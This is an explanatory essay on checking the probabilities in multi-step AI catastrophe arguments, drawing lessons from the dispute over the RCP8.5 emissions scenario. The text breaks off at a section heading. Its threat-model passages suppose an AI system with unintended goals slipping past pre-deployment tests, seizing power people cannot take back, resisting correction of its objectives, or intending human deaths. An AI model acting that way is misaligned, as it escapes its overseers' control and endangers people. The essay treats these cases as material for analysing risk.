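# Checking AI catastrophe arguments that depend on many steps: lessons from the dispute over extreme emissions scenarios

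## Scenarios, forecasts and arguments made of steps

Many arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe describe a sequence in which somebody builds a very capable system, something goes wrong with it, and people fail to contain the damage. Each step depends on the ones before it, so estimating how likely the catastrophe is requires estimating how likely every step is. Often the person making the argument has put a number on one or two steps and left the rest to intuition. The outcome is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, so nobody can check the argument by waiting to see what happens.

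Climate researchers had a long public dispute about a similar weakness. The dispute concerned RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway that many people presented as "business as usual" until April 2026, when the team designing the next set of climate scenarios called such emissions implausible. Arguments about AI catastrophe and about emissions scenarios use the same few terms and two rules of probability.

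### Scenario, projection and forecast

A family is planning the drive to the airport. "Suppose the highway closes" is a scenario, which describes something that could happen and doesn't need a probability. A navigation app calculates that the drive would take two and a half hours with the highway closed. That is a projection, a model's estimate of what would follow if the scenario happened, and it can be right even if the highway never closes. "We have about a 5 percent chance of missing the flight" is a forecast, a claim about what will happen, with a probability attached.

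The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, draws the same lines. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary for users of its climate data, defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of one possible future, and explicitly not a forecast. People who publish a scenario therefore claim that it could happen, but not that it is likely. Under the glossary's definitions, a projection becomes a forecast once someone brands it "most likely", which they can do without any new evidence.

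Another term from climate research, "baseline scenario", is easier than most to mistake for a forecast. Baseline scenarios assume no climate policy beyond what governments have already adopted or planned. The IPCC (2014) describes them as "counterfactual constructions" for comparison with futures in which governments do more. A reader who misses the word "counterfactual" can easily think the baseline is what researchers expect to happen.

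Scenarios without probabilities are still useful. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about strategists at a large mainframe manufacturer. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not asked whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have prepared for the wrong market.

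### "And": steps that must all happen

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Forecasters use it to connect scenarios with forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 and, for many questions, asked for the probability of a harm under specific scenarios of AI progress. Comparing the answers across scenarios gave a partial measure of how much risk rapid progress would add.

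The chain rule extends the idea to a whole sequence. Suppose the family will miss its flight if the highway closes (A), the back road then jams (B), and the delay outlasts the hour they have to spare (C). The probability of all three is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose the highway closes on 10 percent of mornings. When it does, diverted traffic jams the back road 60 percent of the time, and when both happen, the delay exceeds an hour half the time. The chance of all three happening on a given morning is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 3 percent.

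The word "given" matters here because each later probability applies only to mornings when the earlier events have happened. Across all mornings, the back road might jam only 10 percent of the time, and a delay of over an hour might occur only 5 percent of the time. Someone who multiplied those figures would get 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05, or one chance in 2,000, which is sixty times too low. The three events tend to happen together because the closure helps cause the other two. Dependence can also make a later event less likely. If the radio reports closures at dawn and the family sets out early, a closure reduces the chance of a ruinous delay.

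An argument is conjunctive if every stage it lists must happen. Adding a stage can never make the whole sequence more probable, and makes it less probable unless the new stage is certain. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that the disaster is at most as probable as any one of its conditions. This limit applies only to the path described, and the disaster may also happen in other ways.

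### "Or": any one path is enough

They might oversleep, for instance. For two paths X and Y to the same outcome, the rule is:

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y)

If the chance of oversleeping is 2 percent, the two paths add up to 5 percent. That sum double-counts the rare mornings when both things go wrong, so the actual total is slightly lower. If oversleeping is independent of traffic, it is 4.94 percent. An argument is disjunctive when any one of several paths is enough. Adding another path can only raise the total or, if the other paths already cover it, leave the total unchanged.

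The two forms turn into each other when the question changes from disaster to survival. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways. In four of them a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intends the killing, and in the fifth nobody does. Any one pathway is enough for disaster, so people must block all five to survive, which is an "and". If they had a 90 percent chance of blocking each pathway, given that they had blocked the others, they would have about a 59 percent chance of blocking all five. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that a pessimist can list the many things that must go right for people to survive, just as an optimist can list the many things that must go wrong for disaster to happen.

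### Threat models

A threat model is an account of how an AI system could come to cause a specified harm, step by step. The term suggests an attacker, and some companies use it that way. Meta's definition, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, concerns how "different threat actors" could use advanced AI to bring about a catastrophe. But some AI risks, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out, have no clear attacker. The broader sense of "threat model" covers both kinds of case. A generic chain without an attacker might run:

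1. A company builds a highly capable AI system.
2. The system has goals that its makers did not intend.
3. The company deploys it.
4. The system gains power over things that people depend on.
5. People cannot take that power back.

Each line is a stage, and its probability should be estimated on the assumption that all the stages above it have happened. At stage 3, for example, a company is almost certain to deploy a capable system, but whether it will deploy one with unintended goals depends on whether its tests reveal those goals and on what its managers do about the results. Good testing would make deployment much less likely for a system with unintended goals than for capable systems in general. If the tests missed the system's faults, the two probabilities would be about the same.

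Modest disagreements about single stages can produce a large disagreement about a whole chain like this. Someone who gives every stage an 80 percent probability arrives at 33 percent for the whole, while someone who gives every stage 50 percent arrives at 3 percent.

Some researchers do put a number on every step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to choose plausible pathways from a hazard, such as a model capability, to a concrete harm, break each pathway into discrete, measurable steps, and estimate each step. It applies this method to cyberattacks that use AI. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so there are past cases to draw on for at least some of those steps, but there are none for stages 4 and 5 above with a system powerful enough to threaten humanity as a whole.

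The generic chain has a single route to disaster. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, draw a tree with two. Their first question is whether transformative AI arrives at all, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people (probability p₁). The next is whether it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), and after that comes the question of whether its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃). If they do, the result is doom. If the goals start out sound, they may still go wrong later, and doom then follows if the system is not corrigible, which here means that it fails to correct its own objectives (p₄). The steps along each path multiply, and the two paths add:

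p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The two probabilities can simply be added, because the goals cannot be both sound and unsound at the start. With every probability at one half, the formula gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent. It gives almost the same total, 19.5 percent, if transformative AI is certain to arrive, takeover and initial misalignment each have a probability of 0.3, and p₄ is 0.5. Growiec and Prettner chose these values as illustrations. Still, two people who shared only their totals could nearly agree without learning that one gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving and the other considers it certain.

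### What p(doom) means

The left-hand side of that formula, p(doom), is now a common informal term, well outside economics, for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Definitions of catastrophe vary a good deal. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) states at the outset of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he means extinction by AI. Growiec and Prettner are less consistent. In a footnote, they say p(doom) typically refers to extinction within this century, but their formula also counts permanent disempowerment, in which people survive without control over their future.

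Surveys have the same ambiguity. A 2023 survey of AI researchers included a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Those figures don't separate extinction from disempowerment, and many respondents might not have called disempowerment "doom". In *quick polls on agi doom*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80 percent of respondents did not count disempowerment as doom, though only 21 people answered.

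A reader's comment on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) shows how two people who expect the same outcome can give very different values of p(doom). In the commenter's invented conversation, Alice says 90 percent, meaning disempowerment, and Bob says 5 percent, meaning extinction. Both expect disempowerment, and neither is especially worried about extinction. They disagree about whether disempowerment is an acceptable tradeoff for building AI, but their numbers don't reflect this. King also complains that a p(doom) may refer to the next ten years or the next two hundred, and may or may not assume that someone has already built human-level AI.

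A forecast's deadline can also change when someone repeats it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". About a week later Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him accurately but then restated the forecast as a greater than 10 percent chance "by 2030". If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10 percent chance by 2036 would mean only about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030.

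Shendruk's main objection is that such a number is "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has data on AI-caused extinction. Shendruk is right that there is no such data, but that doesn't make the probability small, and there may still be evidence for some of the steps leading to extinction.

A well-specified forecast at least makes disagreement visible. Harford cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to tie them to an objective measure and a deadline. He notes that waiting for the deadline doesn't help if the prediction is that everyone dies. Tetlock is part of a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that has AI systems forecast smaller disasters as well. Those systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5 percent. Hubinger's forecast is for a worse outcome by an earlier date, but the two still conflict. If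 AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a billion people by 2050, so anyone who gives the first event more than a 10 percent chance must give the second at least as much.

### The emissions comparison and the questions of an audit

The emissions dispute is a useful comparison because people with opposite aims publicly treated a scenario as a forecast. Detlef van Vuuren, a climate scientist at Utrecht University, told Science Feedback's *What is RCP8.5?* that scenarios "are not predictions" but ways to explore possible trajectories. People who called RCP8.5 business as usual had treated it as the expected future. When the new scenarios appeared, President Trump declared that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were wrong, which also treats a scenario as a prediction, in this case a failed one. The comparison is also useful because researchers can measure emissions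 every year and check them against the pathway. Science Feedback discusses only the climate. Applying the comparison to AI is an inference from the similar structure of the arguments, and it is weakest where AI has nothing comparable to measure.

To audit a catastrophe argument is to take it apart and put these questions to the pieces:

- What exactly is the outcome, by what date, and on what assumptions?
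- What does the starting scenario assume, and has anyone given it a probability?
- Which stages must all happen, and which of them have no number?
- Does each number answer the question "given everything earlier in the chain", and what evidence supports it?
- Which other paths lead to the same outcome, and how far do they overlap?
- How uncertain are the numbers, and how likely is it that the argument itself has the wrong structure?
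- Who put this scenario at the center, why, and what does its name suggest to someone who reads no further?

The same questions apply to reassuring arguments. The claim that people could always switch off a dangerous system also depends on several steps: someone must notice the danger in time, the people in charge must agree to act, and the switch must still work.

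## How RCP8.5 came to be called business as usual

RCP8.5 began as an input for climate models, which calculate how the atmosphere and oceans respond to greenhouse gases. Energy modelers supply the future quantities of those gases. They combine assumptions about population, income, technology and policy to estimate how much energy people will use, which fuels they will burn and how much they will emit. Each climate model run takes so much computing power that modeling centers can try only a few of these scenarios.

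By the mid-2000s the standard scenarios dated from the late 1990s, and the IPCC asked researchers for new ones. Hausfather (2019) explains in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that the IPCC's next report was due in 2013, so climate modelers needed their inputs by 2010, which was too soon for anyone to build a full set of social and economic futures. To save time, the researchers chose four levels of radiative forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance caused mainly by greenhouse gases, in watts per square meter) and picked a published scenario to represent each. Other teams would write the social and economic stories in parallel, and the researchers would combine them with the climate work later.

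### A pathway near the top of the range

The results were the "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, each named for its forcing in 2100 (RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5). *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) reports that 37 of the 324 published scenarios reviewed met the selection criteria. As a set, the RCPs had to span the range in the literature, with forcings about 2 watts per square meter apart so that climate models would give distinguishable results. The designers also wanted an even number of pathways so that users wouldn't take a middle one for the best guess, but many users later took the highest one for the best guess.

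Roughly 90 percent of the published baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy, end with less forcing than RCP8.5. That doesn't mean the world had a 10 percent chance of going higher, because modelers publish scenarios to explore possibilities and don't sample them at random. Still, the review found around 40 scenarios with similar forcing, so RCP8.5 was not an isolated result.

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world in which population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, and countries rely on domestic fuels. Energy intensity (the energy used per dollar of output) improves by only 0.5 percent a year, half the historical rate, and energy demand almost triples. Because low-carbon technology also improves slowly, fossil fuels meet most of that demand, and coal use rises almost tenfold.

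Later accounts give smaller multiples for coal. Hausfather puts coal use in 2100 at 6.5 times its 2019 level, and McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, cite a fivefold rise, the figure critics most often use. Part of the difference probably comes from the starting year. World coal use grew by nearly half in the decade before 2011, so the same endpoint is a smaller multiple of a later year's use.

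Detlef van Vuuren, who led the 2011 overview, told Hausfather that emissions get as high as in RCP8.5 only through "a combination of factors", such as high population growth together with heavy coal use. Many more combinations lead to a forcing of 6 or 7, in the middle of the range. RCP8.5 therefore requires several unusual assumptions to hold at once.

### How the label spread

In the founding paper, Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 a "relatively conservative business as usual case", with low incomes, a large population and only modest gains in energy intensity. They meant that it was at the high end of many possible futures without climate policy, but readers repeated the phrase without that qualification. Riahi later told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer".

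*How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) traces climate researchers' use of the phrase "business as usual" to the IPCC's first report, in 1990, which included a business-as-usual scenario for where the world was heading. Ten years later the IPCC's scenario writers rejected the idea, calling a single scenario of that kind "neither desirable nor possible". But to estimate what a climate policy achieves, researchers need to compare it with a future without the policy, and RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs that assumed no climate policy.

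Richard Moss and colleagues, who described the new scenario process in 2010, had warned against using RCP8.5 as the reference case for the other three pathways, because each pathway came from a different model with different assumptions about society and technology. The social and economic half of the project was supposed to solve this. Its Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which include a range of no-policy futures, appeared in 2017, about five years late. By then hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 business as usual. Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, told Hausfather that only a "vanishingly small number" of climate and energy modelers understood why the RCPs and SSPs existed.

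Papers described RCP8.5 in different ways and made different mistakes. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reef experiments, presents RCP8.5 as the "business-as-usual" scenario and says it is "based on the absence of future efforts to reduce emissions". The description is right about the no-policy assumption but omits that most other no-policy scenarios had lower emissions. A South Korean study, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, says the world will reach the carbon dioxide level of RCP8.5 "if the current carbon dioxide emissions continue (Business As Usual)". Read literally, this is false, because emissions in RCP8.5 keep growing. The study then compares damage under RCP8.5 with damage under RCP4.5 to predict what policy could achieve. Some of that difference comes from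 RCP8.5's larger population and slower technology, so the comparison wrongly attributes it to policy. Moss and colleagues had warned about this problem.

The US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment went further and described current emissions as tracking RCP8.5. Peters objected that "all scenarios will look like they are on track in the early years", because modelers start them all from the same base year. Press releases, news reports and campaigners then left out most of the remaining caveats. Pielke and Ritchie compare this process to a game of telephone.

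People still disagree about whether the IPCC itself called RCP8.5 business as usual. Pielke and Ritchie say that it did, and that it gave the scenario a special status over hundreds of other baselines. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Scenarios and Reality* denies that either the most recent IPCC report or the US assessment used the label. The reply may be right about the wording, but people who read that emissions are tracking a pathway will naturally conclude that the world is on it.

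### The objection about coal

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, criticized the scenarios themselves rather than the label, arguing that scenario makers had overestimated how much coal people would ever produce. Geologists distinguish reserves, known deposits that companies can extract with current technology at current prices, from resources, which also include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to mine. The scenarios' production outlooks started from assessments of all the coal in the ground. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi traced the resulting bias to the 1970s. After allowing for it, they judged RCP8.5 and similar coal-heavy scenarios "exceptionally unlikely" and advised against using the newest version as a research priority or a policy benchmark.

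If they were right, RCP8.5 was a poor guide even to a world in which governments ignored climate change. The SSP results supported the same conclusion. Their highest scenario, SSP5-8.5, replaced RCP8.5 and reached the same forcing with a small population and very fast economic growth. Only one of the five SSP storylines could produce emissions that high, and in some models it was hard to produce them at all.

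### The exchange of 2020

In January 2020 Hausfather and Peters took the argument to a wider audience with a commentary in *Nature* that called the business-as-usual story misleading. They wrote that coal use appeared to have peaked, whereas RCP8.5 assumed it would grow fivefold. Current policies, they wrote, would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, against about 5°C under RCP8.5. They also thought the label did harm, because people who believe 5°C is the default may give up, and analysts who start from such high emissions may overestimate the cost of cutting them. They also blamed the scenario makers for publishing scenarios without even rough likelihoods, which left users to make up their own. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a research center in Canada, summarizes their case and the replies to it.

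The climate scientist Michael Mann replied at once in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020). He pointed out that the commentary was an opinion piece, and that a peer-reviewed study from 2016 had put warming under current policies at 3.2°C, with up to a 17 percent chance of more than 4.1°C. Even that study left out carbon-cycle feedbacks, in which warming causes forests, soils or frozen ground to release more greenhouse gas. By Mann's account, that season's fires in Australia had released roughly twice as much carbon as a year of the country's fossil fuel use. He thought warming above 4°C was very difficult to rule out.

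Mann's point is about warming, though, and the commentary was mainly about emissions. People could emit much less than RCP8.5 assumes and still get more warming than they expect, if the climate is more sensitive or the feedbacks are stronger than the models suggest. That is a good reason to study very hot futures, but it doesn't support the claim that RCP8.5's emissions are what happens by default. The one measurement Hausfather reports also suggests that feedbacks alone would not raise the forcing from much lower emissions to RCP8.5's level. When researchers gave climate models RCP8.5's emissions and used the models to calculate the concentrations, forcing in 2100 was 0.25 watts per square meter higher on average, while neighboring RCPs are about 2 apart. Models of that generation represented some feedbacks poorly, including thawing permafrost, so the real figure could be larger.

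Another climate scientist, Gavin Schmidt (2020), wrote in *BAU wow wow* that he was happy to stop saying "business as usual", and noted that the last IPCC report had already suggested this. But he found the question "just not very substantive". The dispute might have ended there if it had been only about the name.

In August 2020, however, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario itself in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They added up human carbon dioxide emissions since 2005, from both fossil fuels and land-use change, and found that the total was within 1 percent of RCP8.5's. For later years they combined this record with projections from the International Energy Agency. RCP8.5 was still the closest match in 2030. By 2050 the total fell between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5, and they recommended RCP8.5 as the prudent choice because the agency's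 figures left out feedbacks. They also cited an estimate of a 35 percent chance that emissions would exceed RCP8.5 by 2100, far above the well under 1 percent that *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* later gave for SSP5-8.5. Their institute, Woodwell Climate, presented the result in *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* as vindicating a scenario that others had dismissed as alarmist.

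Hausfather and Peters replied in the same journal that the match depended on land use. Estimates of emissions from clearing forests and plowing land are very uncertain, and Schwalm's team had assumed that these emissions would rise, whereas in the RCPs and SSPs they fall. Hausfather and Peters calculated that cumulative emissions in both 2030 and 2050 would be closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 than to RCP8.5. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy answered that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when modelers said they would. They added that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is what matters for the climate, and that RCP8.5 was the closest match to that too.

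A matching total is weak evidence about where emissions are going, though they are right that the atmosphere responds to the total, whatever its source. Suppose a scenario starts at 40 units a year and adds one unit every year, reaching 54 in its fifteenth year. Actual emissions follow it up to 50 and then stay flat for four years. Over the whole period, the actual total is 695 units and the scenario's is 705, a difference of 1.4 percent. But by the fifteenth year, annual emissions are 7 percent below the scenario's and have stopped growing, while the scenario has them growing for decades. Something similar happened with RCP8.5. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions roughly followed it until the early 2010s and then flattened, and that over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

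Total emissions can also match the scenario because two errors cancel, with land-use emissions above it and fossil emissions below it. RCP8.5 gets its very high emissions late in the century from coal, so a shortfall in fossil emissions is better evidence of whether it will happen than an excess from cleared forests is.

The dispute may not matter much for planning up to the 2040s, because the projected climate hardly differs between scenarios until near the middle of the century. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium concluded that RCP8.5 remained useful over that period, and that "high-emissions scenario" was a reasonable name for it. Eos' *The Debate over the United Nations Energy Emissions Projections* found that everyone seemed to agree on dropping "business as usual", because the world already has climate policies. The disagreement was about what researchers should use the scenario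 for.

### From a bad label to a charge of misconduct

In 2021, Pielke and Ritchie called the continuing misuse of scenarios "one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity" of the century so far. They compared it to a case in cancer research, where scientists published nearly 250 studies on a supposed breast cancer cell line after others had conclusively shown that it came from a skin cancer. In climate research, they counted almost 7,200 papers using RCP8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021.

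The count, which came from a Google Scholar search, shows how common the scenario was, but not how many of those papers called it business as usual or depended on its being likely. A physicist can use RCP8.5 to see how a model behaves under strong forcing without making any claim about the future, whereas nobody can learn about breast cancer from skin cancer cells they have mistaken for breast cancer cells. The analogy works better for studies like the South Korean one, whose policy conclusion depends on the baseline.

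Pielke and Ritchie argued that all of the IPCC's baseline scenarios, not just RCP8.5, had too much coal in them, including a "green growth" future in which coal use stays above current levels until after 2080. They also stated that human-caused climate change is real and calls for policy. They acknowledged that opponents of climate policy were exploiting the problem with the scenarios, and thought those opponents had a good point.

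In its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC said that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 do not represent a typical business-as-usual projection and are useful only as high-end, high-risk scenarios. It considered such high emissions much less likely than they had seemed in the previous round of reports, but did not rule them out.

By then the scenario had become a political target. In 2023 Project 2025, a conservative policy plan for a second Trump term, called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios" based on RCP8.5. In May 2025 a White House executive order on "gold standard" science listed RCP8.5 among its examples of how the previous administration had used science misleadingly. The order correctly said that scientists had warned that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". But in the passage that McSweeney and colleagues reproduce,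 the order criticizes agencies for using RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, which is a fair description of RCP8.5 and the purpose it was designed for.

### The new scenarios of April 2026

On April 7, 2026, the group that designs the standard scenarios for climate models published its plan for the next round, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026). The group wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", given the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. It cited Hausfather and Peters's 2020 commentary as its source.

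Van Vuuren and colleagues called a scenario plausible if its likelihood was non-negligible, but they gave no threshold and declined to put probabilities on any scenario. They described plausibility as a subjective judgment. That judgment also ignores the damage that climate change would do to economies and societies, which all the scenarios leave out. The omission matters most at the top of the range, because a world that warms by 3°C or more may not be able to keep growing and burning fuel as the scenarios assume.

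The names of the seven new scenarios refer only to emissions. The one called High has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, governments abandon climate policy, interest in fossil fuels revives, and renewable energy stops getting cheaper, perhaps because materials run short. By the end of the century, annual emissions are about a third higher than today's. The paper's estimate of warming in 2100 is almost 3.5°C, and McSweeney and colleagues give about 3.3°C, with a range from 2.5°C to 4.4°C. These early estimates for High come from a simple climate model, and the full models may change them. Under SSP5-8.5, the best estimate was 4.4°C for the last two decades of the century.

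The new range still includes warming above 4°C, as Mann had insisted it should, but reaching it now requires a stronger climate response than expected as well as high emissions. The White House order had objected that coal use under RCP8.5 exceeded recoverable reserves, but that alone doesn't make a scenario implausible. In the High scenario, people also burn considerably more fossil fuel than total current reserves, though much less than estimated resources. The designers consider this possible because better technology or higher prices can make more deposits worth extracting. Whether such a scenario is plausible depends on how much fuel it needs beyond current reserves and at what cost.

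This time the designers tried to prevent the same misunderstanding. They wrote that High is "clearly" not a business-as-usual scenario and is not the no-policy reference for the other scenarios. They also warned against treating their Medium scenario, which continues the policies of 2025, as the most likely future.

The new set also drops the lowest pathways, so the range narrowed at both ends. Many of the old low scenarios had emissions falling quickly in the 2020s, which didn't happen. In the lowest new scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7°C and then declines, according to Chris Smith, one of the paper's authors. He told McSweeney and colleagues that it is "now not possible" to limit warming to 1.5°C in the short or medium term. Van Vuuren put the world's current course at 2.5°C to 3°C.

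### Did the world change, or was the scenario always wrong?

Smith credits people's efforts for the improved outlook. He says RCP8.5 was a plausible future in 2010 and "we've now made it an implausible future" by curbing emissions. Conditions at the time give his view some support. In the decade before RCP8.5 came out, world emissions had grown by 30 percent and coal use by nearly 50 percent, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries.

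Hausfather had made a similar point in 2019, though he wrote that unabated growth in coal use may have been a reasonable assumption in 2010, before new technology and climate policy made it quite unlikely. But RCP8.5 had been a high-end case from the start. Its designers considered it no more likely than the other no-policy futures, most of which had lower emissions. Van Vuuren said of RCP8.5 in 2026, "It's never been a likely outcome," though in 2019 he still defended forcing levels around 8.5 as possible.

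Pielke and Ritchie's essay supports a harsher conclusion. They trace the coal assumption to flawed reports from the late 1980s that described virtually unlimited and very cheap coal in China and Siberia, and they argue that each generation of scenarios inherited the error. If they are right, the world was never heading toward RCP8.5, so it did not escape that path, and the 2026 decision was a late correction of the error.

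Both accounts can be partly right. Ten years of rapid growth made it reasonable to imagine a few more decades of it, but didn't establish that there was enough cheap coal for a century. Emissions have since flattened. How much of that to credit to policy and cheap renewables depends on what would have happened without them, and RCP8.5 is a poor estimate of that. In the SSPs, the middle-of-the-road storyline without climate policy leads to a forcing of about 6.5 watts per square meter. Measuring progress from 8.5 exaggerates it, and repeats the original mistake of treating an extreme case as business as usual.

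### The claim that the IPCC admitted an error

On May 16, 2026, President Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee just admitted" its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. Several newspapers and websites repeated the claim. The *New York Post* reported that the IPCC "had quietly adjusted" its scenarios, and the *Australian* wrote that scientists had dropped their "apocalyptic forecasts".

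The IPCC had made no such admission. It assesses research that others publish, and it neither wrote the April paper nor owns the scenarios, which come from a project of the World Climate Research Programme, a separate UN body. Van Vuuren says the project treated the IPCC's input like any other review comment. The IPCC was more involved in the original RCPs. It asked for new scenarios and held an expert meeting in September 2007 that helped settle the four forcing levels, but it left outside researchers to develop the scenarios.

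In the April paper, van Vuuren and colleagues judged only that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 had become implausible. They did not find that projections of the warming from such emissions were wrong. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate was that RCP8.5 would bring 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of the century, and that estimate could be exactly right even if the world never burns enough coal to produce those emissions.

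## What happens when the emissions chain is given probabilities

It takes several separate calculations to get from the coal in RCP8.5 to the 4.3°C of warming that the IPCC projected from it. An emissions pathway gives the amount of greenhouse gas people release each year. Oceans, soils and forests absorb part of it, and the rest raises the concentration in the air. That concentration determines the forcing, which warms the planet over decades. The damage from that warming also depends on where people live and how well they have prepared.

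Climate modelers were mostly unconcerned by the dispute over RCP8.5. Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, says this is because every link in the emissions chain is quite uncertain. Lower emissions can therefore have impacts similar to those expected from higher emissions if carbon-cycle feedbacks are stronger or the climate is more sensitive than expected.

Each link in the climate chain has a range of possible values, whereas a stage in a threat model either happens or doesn't. The useful number for a link is therefore an exceedance probability, the probability that a quantity ends up above a stated threshold.

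### Why a percentile of scenarios is not a probability

Marcus Sarofim and colleagues point out in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) that nobody designed the published scenarios to be equally likely. RCP8.5's place near the 90th percentile of those scenarios therefore did not mean there was a 10 percent chance of exceeding it.

Suppose modelers have published 100 scenarios, 10 of them above 8.5 watts per square meter. A research program then pays for 20 more scenarios above that level. The share above 8.5 rises from 10 percent to 25 percent (30 of 120), although nothing about coal, solar panels or population has changed. If researchers had instead added scenarios with very low emissions, the share would have fallen just as arbitrarily.

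To get a real probability, someone has to judge how likely each future is, and climate researchers have disagreed for 25 years about whether anyone should. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC projected between 1.4 and 5.8°C of warming by 2100 without saying which part of that range was more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that policymakers can't weigh a risk without some idea of its probability. He argued that if experts wouldn't supply one, users of the projections would make up their own.

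Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, and that nobody can observe the future of society repeatedly. People also make choices, and may change course because of what they have learned. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that probabilities based on expert opinion would hide this uncertainty.

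Schneider was right about the users, since everyone who called RCP8.5 business as usual was in effect giving it a high probability. But Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the 2026 scenarios, still side mostly with Grübler and Nakicenovic. They acknowledge that other researchers have produced probabilistic emissions projections, but say these depend on subjective judgments that are "not widely shared across the community". Yet they expect experts to consider the highest and lowest of the new scenarios less likely than the ones in between, and they dropped emissions as high as SSP5-8.5's as implausible. Those are also judgments about probability, and they are harder to check because they have no numbers.

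### Ten million runs

Sarofim and colleagues assigned probabilities to the emissions chain. They started with 10,000 emissions futures that Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, had constructed to be equally probable. The institute had relied mainly on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their probabilities. The experts estimated how population, incomes and emissions per dollar of output might change up to 2300, and had to allow for future climate policy.

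The researchers then ran each of the 10,000 futures through FaIR, a climate model simple enough to run millions of times, using 1,001 different settings. A setting specifies, for example, how readily the land and oceans take up carbon and how strongly temperature responds to forcing. Each setting closely reproduces the temperature record, and together they match the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity. This produced 10,010,000 runs, all counted as equally probable. An exceedance probability is the share of runs above the threshold.

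In 2100, carbon dioxide emissions exceeded those of SSP5-8.5 in 3 of the 10,000 futures, or 0.03 percent. Forcing exceeded 8.5 watts per square meter in 0.53 percent of the runs, about eighteen times as often. The median forcing was 5.1, and 90 percent of runs fell between 3.3 and 7.1. The same comparison for three lower scenarios shows that the gap is not the same everywhere:

| Scenario and its forcing level | Emissions in 2100 above the scenario's | Forcing above the level in 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
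|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 0.03% | 0.53% | 6.9% | 20% |
| SSP3-7.0 | 1.2% | 7.2% | 22% | 32% |
| SSP4-6.0 | 42% | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| SSP2-4.5 | 66% | 68% | 65% | 62% |

For the two highest scenarios, the forcing is much more likely than the emissions. For SSP2-4.5, forcing and emissions are about equally likely, and for SSP4-6.0 the forcing is less likely.

### Why the outcome is more likely than the pathway

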